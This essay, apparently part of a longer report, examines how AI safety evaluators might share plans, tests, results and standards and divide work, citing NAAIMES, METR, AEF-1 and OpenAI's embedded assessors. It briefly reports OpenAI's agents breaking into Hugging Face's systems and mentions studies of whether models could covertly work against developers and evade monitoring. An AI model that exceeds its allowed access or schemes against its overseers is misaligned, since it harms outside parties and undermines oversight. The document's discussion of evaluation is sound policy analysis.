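A map would help more if the groups have similar priorities. Suppose five groups each pick one of ten risks to test. If they pick at random, they cover 4.1 risks on average, so knowing one another's plans would let them cover about one more. Now suppose each group has a 50% chance of picking the most talked-about risk and otherwise picks at random from the other nine. They then cover only 3.2 on average. Groups that share funders and read the same research probably cluster somewhat like this. With a map, they might still deliberately test the most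 prominent risk twice if they think it deserves it.

Evaluators already write down much of what a map would need. NAAIMES considers it best practice to preregister an evaluation, which means documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments before starting work on the model. The researchers agree on this plan among themselves, so publishing it would be an extra step.

Publishing plans has risks. A company that knew the tasks in advance could train its model to pass them. A small group that saw a larger one's plan might also drop a project that would have been a useful check.

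*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from Canada's AI safety institute published by the country's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to state why they developed an evaluation, which risks it covers and the contexts to which the results apply. Evaluators should hold back sensitive details, such as datasets on biological weapons or ways round a model's safeguards, according to UK AISI's summary. Similar advice could apply to planned evaluations, for which the risk, the model and a start date would usually be enough for another group to notice an overlap.

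### Sharing tests

A test for an AI agent consists of instructions, the files and software that the agent can use, and code that scores what it did. If a group writes all this for its own testing software, another group has to rebuild the test before running it. METR's Task Standard specified how to package these parts so that anyone with compatible software could load a task and try it on a model of their choice. UK AISI's Inspect software also keeps the parts separate, so a tester can reuse someone else's tasks and scoring rules and change only the model or the prompts.

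In its July 2026 guidance, NAAIMES gives Inspect and Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore, as examples of software evaluators can use. Both include many public benchmarks. Open Philanthropy notes that two government institutes, UK AISI and its American counterpart, used METR's tasks when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release.

Sharing a test saves the most work when the test is slow to build, as with METR's long tasks. The main risk is that a fault in a shared test affects everyone who uses it.

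Suppose each new test has a 10% chance of a serious fault. If five groups build their own tests independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one test is faulty, but only a 0.001% chance that all five are. If the groups share one test, there is a 10% chance that all five get a wrong result. On average, a tenth of the results are wrong either way. But with a shared test, the groups' results may agree even when the test is faulty, so nobody has a reason to look for the fault. If just one group used its own test, a difference between its results and the others' would give them a reason to look.

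Sharing also makes errors in a test easier to find and fix, an advantage this calculation leaves out. Five groups that read the records of the same test have more chances to notice a mistake, such as a wrong file name in the instructions, and one repair fixes the test for all of them.

### Sharing results

An evaluator can skip a test if it can find an existing result and trust it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents an online tool that combines published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Much of the data comes from Every Eval Ever, a shared format with converters for results from Inspect and other testing software. The tool shows who reported each score and which details are missing. The researchers did not want to give evaluators another form to fill in, because few people had used earlier checklists, which had also duplicated effort between teams.

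Even matching model names across sources takes work, because one source may list a model as "gpt-4" and another as "OpenAI GPT-4". Someone who searches for one name could miss a result filed under the other and repeat the test.

Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the collection had results from only one party, so published repeats of exactly the same test seem rare. But the collection covers AI benchmarks of all kinds, and repeats may be more common for safety tests of the leading models. It also leaves out unpublished runs, and the figure doesn't count near-identical benchmarks with different names as repeats.

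When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 52% of cases. Readers can seldom find out why, because 96.5% of the results were reported without at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider both reported a result, outsiders recorded 16.6% of these settings and developers recorded none. Recording the settings would take evaluators very little work compared with running the tests, and would make existing repeat tests much more useful.

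### Common standards for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, has concentrated on standards for the terms on which evaluators work with companies, rather than for how they run their tests. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, hosted the forum's public launch in San Diego. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists the speakers, who came from organisations including METR, the research organisation RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

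The AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. For example, the company that provides the AI system must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. Evaluators complete a checklist, which should let readers compare the independence of two evaluations without studying each contract. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the forum with over 100 signatories, lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters.

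AEF-1 has not become a general rule. In September 2026, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that outside evaluators still had no uniform rules and had much less power than the companies they assessed.

Organisations that adopt the same standard may share its gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the AEF-1 checklist has a question on whether staff on an evaluation also work for the company being evaluated or a direct competitor, but none on whether they recently left one or are about to join. The journal PNAS, by contrast, considers competing interests from the previous 48 months. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one of its evaluators was discussing a job there, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR seems to have been open about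 the talks, since Bak-Coleman cites its own disclosures.

The general duty to disclose conflicts could also cover a job offer. But a reader who compared only the answers about employment would see the same "No" from an evaluator with no ties to the company and from one who was about to work there. Adding a few questions would fix this. If each evaluator had its own policy, some policies might already include those questions, but readers would have to study every policy to find out which.

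NAAIMES has concentrated on how evaluators run their tests. The network's first best practice guidance, published in July 2026, advises evaluators to start by surveying public benchmarks. Before choosing one, they should check what it actually measures, whether it is hard enough to distinguish between the best models, and whether others have already published results on it. They should then record the exact model version, the company that served it, the version of the test code, and all the settings. Someone who followed this advice would find most published overlap before starting, and would leave a record that others could use to replicate the tests.

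The guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly of what models can do. NAAIMES left out tests of agents, attempts to get past safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and human uplift studies. These are harder to standardise, but they are also where evaluators are most likely to use different methods and get results that can't be compared. UK AISI says members plan to work on agents next.

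Standardising the easiest tests first could also attract more work to them. NAAIMES warns that automated scoring can draw evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. If new evaluators all start with the benchmarks installed in Inspect or Moonshot, they will save a lot of time but may all overlook the same risks.

Reports could also follow a common template. UK AISI says participants at a NAAIMES meeting saw some value in templates but left open how flexible they should be, given how much evaluations vary. A human uplift study and an automated question set have little in common beyond the model, the date and the purpose, so a template strict enough to make evaluations of one type comparable would probably suit the other type badly.

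Businesses that buy AI systems have a more direct reason to want common standards. *Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework* describes a scheme in which a supplier shows once that a component meets a standard, and its customers reuse that evidence instead of repeating the assessment. Reuse saves the most work when the component does nearly the same thing in every product. An AI model's risks can change when a company gives it new tools, so evidence about the model alone may not be enough for every customer.

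### Agreeing who does what

Governments, companies and outside groups have different strengths, which suggests one way to divide the work. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, distinguish four ways to develop an evaluation:

- A government institute does all the work itself.
- The institute develops the evaluation together with contractors.
- A third party develops it with a grant.
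- An AI company develops its own.

Having a government institute do everything makes most sense when a test requires classified information, tight security or a high degree of independence from AI companies. However, it may be expensive and does little to help other evaluators develop. Thurnherr and colleagues propose nine criteria for choosing between possible developers, applied in two steps to identify who is capable of developing a given evaluation and who is suitable. They also want governments to support a market of evaluators through public tools, accreditation, clear guidelines and introductions to AI companies.

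Assigning work by type of organisation could prevent a government from building a test that a university group could build better. It is less helpful for dividing work between similar organisations. METR and Apollo Research, for example, are both outside evaluators, so their type doesn't determine which of them should study a particular risk.

Under an early agreement, the US government's institute, now CAISI, and the company Scale AI planned to develop tests together, which Scale AI would then run. AI companies could test a model once and choose to share the results with institutes in several countries, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Scale AI presented this as a way to avoid building testing facilities in every country. It had a commercial interest in the arrangement, but the saving could be real. However, if Scale AI made a mistake,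 every institute that relied on its results would repeat it.

A clearer division of labour came in November 2026, when OpenAI announced that four outside groups would assess it from the inside. This table is based on the details in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Assessor | What it will study | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
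| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Behaviour that developers did not intend, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a further study of monitoring awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks intended for early 2027 |

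The four groups will duplicate little work, though their subjects overlap in useful places. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch a scheming model, and METR may also study OpenAI's monitoring, so one could notice a weakness that the other missed.

OpenAI had to agree to the scope of each assessment, so it also influenced which risks no outside group would examine. Zvi observes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour than the one OpenAI accepted. The groups could have divided the subjects among themselves before asking for access, but OpenAI could still have rejected any part of their plan.

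The assessors will also have different amounts of time and access, which Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises. If Apollo Research finds a problem in monitoring that METR does not, readers may be unable to tell whether the two groups disagree or saw different evidence. OpenAI presents the variety as a strength. It said it wanted a range of "expertise and approaches", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

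Two months earlier, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter had asked for something closer to deliberate overlap, with each company bringing in several evaluation organisations with differing viewpoints and letting them publish where their conclusions differ. The four groups in OpenAI's arrangement cover mostly separate subjects, so they will have few conclusions to compare. But the arrangement does provide several evaluators across a range of risks, which the letter also asks for. The companies' joint pledge at the White House that September was weaker. As quoted by NPR, they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which a company could do by inviting just one.

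Evaluators can also pool their staff. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated together. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. A joint visit spares the company's staff a second round of questions, but it produces only one report. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. A second team that read a sample of the same records by hand would have duplicated some of the work but might have caught errors in the AI analysis.

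### Joint bodies

In 2023 researchers proposed an international consortium that would decide which evaluations mattered most, delegate them and accredit evaluators. They thought evaluators were not varied enough, effort went to the wrong places, and evaluators faced barriers to sharing knowledge. They also worried about a race to lower standards. A central body could help direct effort, but it could reduce variety further if the people who ran it all preferred similar tests.

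No organisation with all these roles seems to exist. NAAIMES, which governments set up in November 2024, comes closest in membership. Its institutes share knowledge, write guidance and run joint testing exercises. The United Kingdom became its coordinator in December 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. But coordinating the network involves much less than assigning tests to its members, and its guidance for third-party evaluators is only advice.

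*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for deeper inspection of AI companies, relies more on shared expectations than on central control. Auditors would use secure access to private information to check companies' claims about safety and security, and assess their systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit of limited length to continuous checks designed to work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor.

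Such levels could help people judge whether an overlap is worthwhile. If an auditor has already examined a company at the lowest level, a second audit at that level will probably rely on similar evidence, but one at a higher level could find things the first auditor could not see. This would work only if auditors applied the levels consistently.

AVERI is trying to put the proposal into practice. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a nonprofit think tank that wants to make outside auditing of leading AI companies effective and universal. It is therefore promoting a system in which many auditors could work, rather than a consortium that hands out assignments.

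Another proposal would pool money instead of decisions about testing. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that donations are too unpredictable to support enough outside assessments, and suggests that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members to start it. A pooled fund could weaken the link between a company's payment and the evaluator that tests it, much as the central fund for pollution auditors did in Gujarat. It could also show who had already received money for which assessment. But the Forum's members are AI companies, so evaluators might still avoid offending them unless someone independent chose who got the money.

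### The case against tight coordination

Coordination uses the same scarce staff time it is meant to save. If ten groups each send two people to a two-hour meeting every fortnight, the meetings take 1,040 hours a year, or about half of one person's working time, not counting preparation or follow-up. If a typical piece of duplicated work wastes a month of one person's time, or about 170 hours, the meetings have to prevent about six duplicates a year to save as much time as they take. A shared list of projects that each group updates for ten minutes a month would take 20 hours a year. It would prevent fewer duplicates, but it would save more time than it took if it prevented one every eight years.

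Agreements on who does what also need updating as circumstances change. A new model can create a risk that no group was assigned, or the group responsible for a risk might lose its funding or access. If the other groups have stopped working on that risk, they will need time to take over. AI Lab Watch's closure did the least harm where other groups already did similar work, and a strict division of labour would have removed much of that protection.

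A joint body can also change its priorities for all its members at once. In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became NAAIMES. The British government presented this as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, and better measurement would help with safety too. But if evaluators outside government had relied on the network to cover a danger, a change in its members' interests could have left that danger uncovered.

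Close coordination may also make people at these organisations think alike, and they could come to share a mistaken idea of what makes an evaluation independent. The organisations already have close ties and share many people. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, is head of governance at Transluce and used to be acting director of CAISI. Transluce hosted the forum's launch, uses its standard and is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. The executive director of SaferAI signed the forum's open letter, as did Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2024 grading rubric for safety frameworks.

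Bak-Coleman gives a possible example. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and has 39 references, nearly all of them specific to AI and around a third by the forum's own people. It doesn't appear to use the large literature on conflicts of interest from fields such as medicine, where journals have long asked about past employment. Reviewers from outside AI might have noticed that the standard had no question about past employment before evaluators adopted it.

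Groups that have to agree before they publish may also hide useful disagreements. If Dan Hendrycks and Zach Stein-Perlman had had to produce a joint scorecard, they would probably have settled their dispute over AI Lab Watch's criteria by choosing weights that neither fully supported, and readers would have seen only the compromise.
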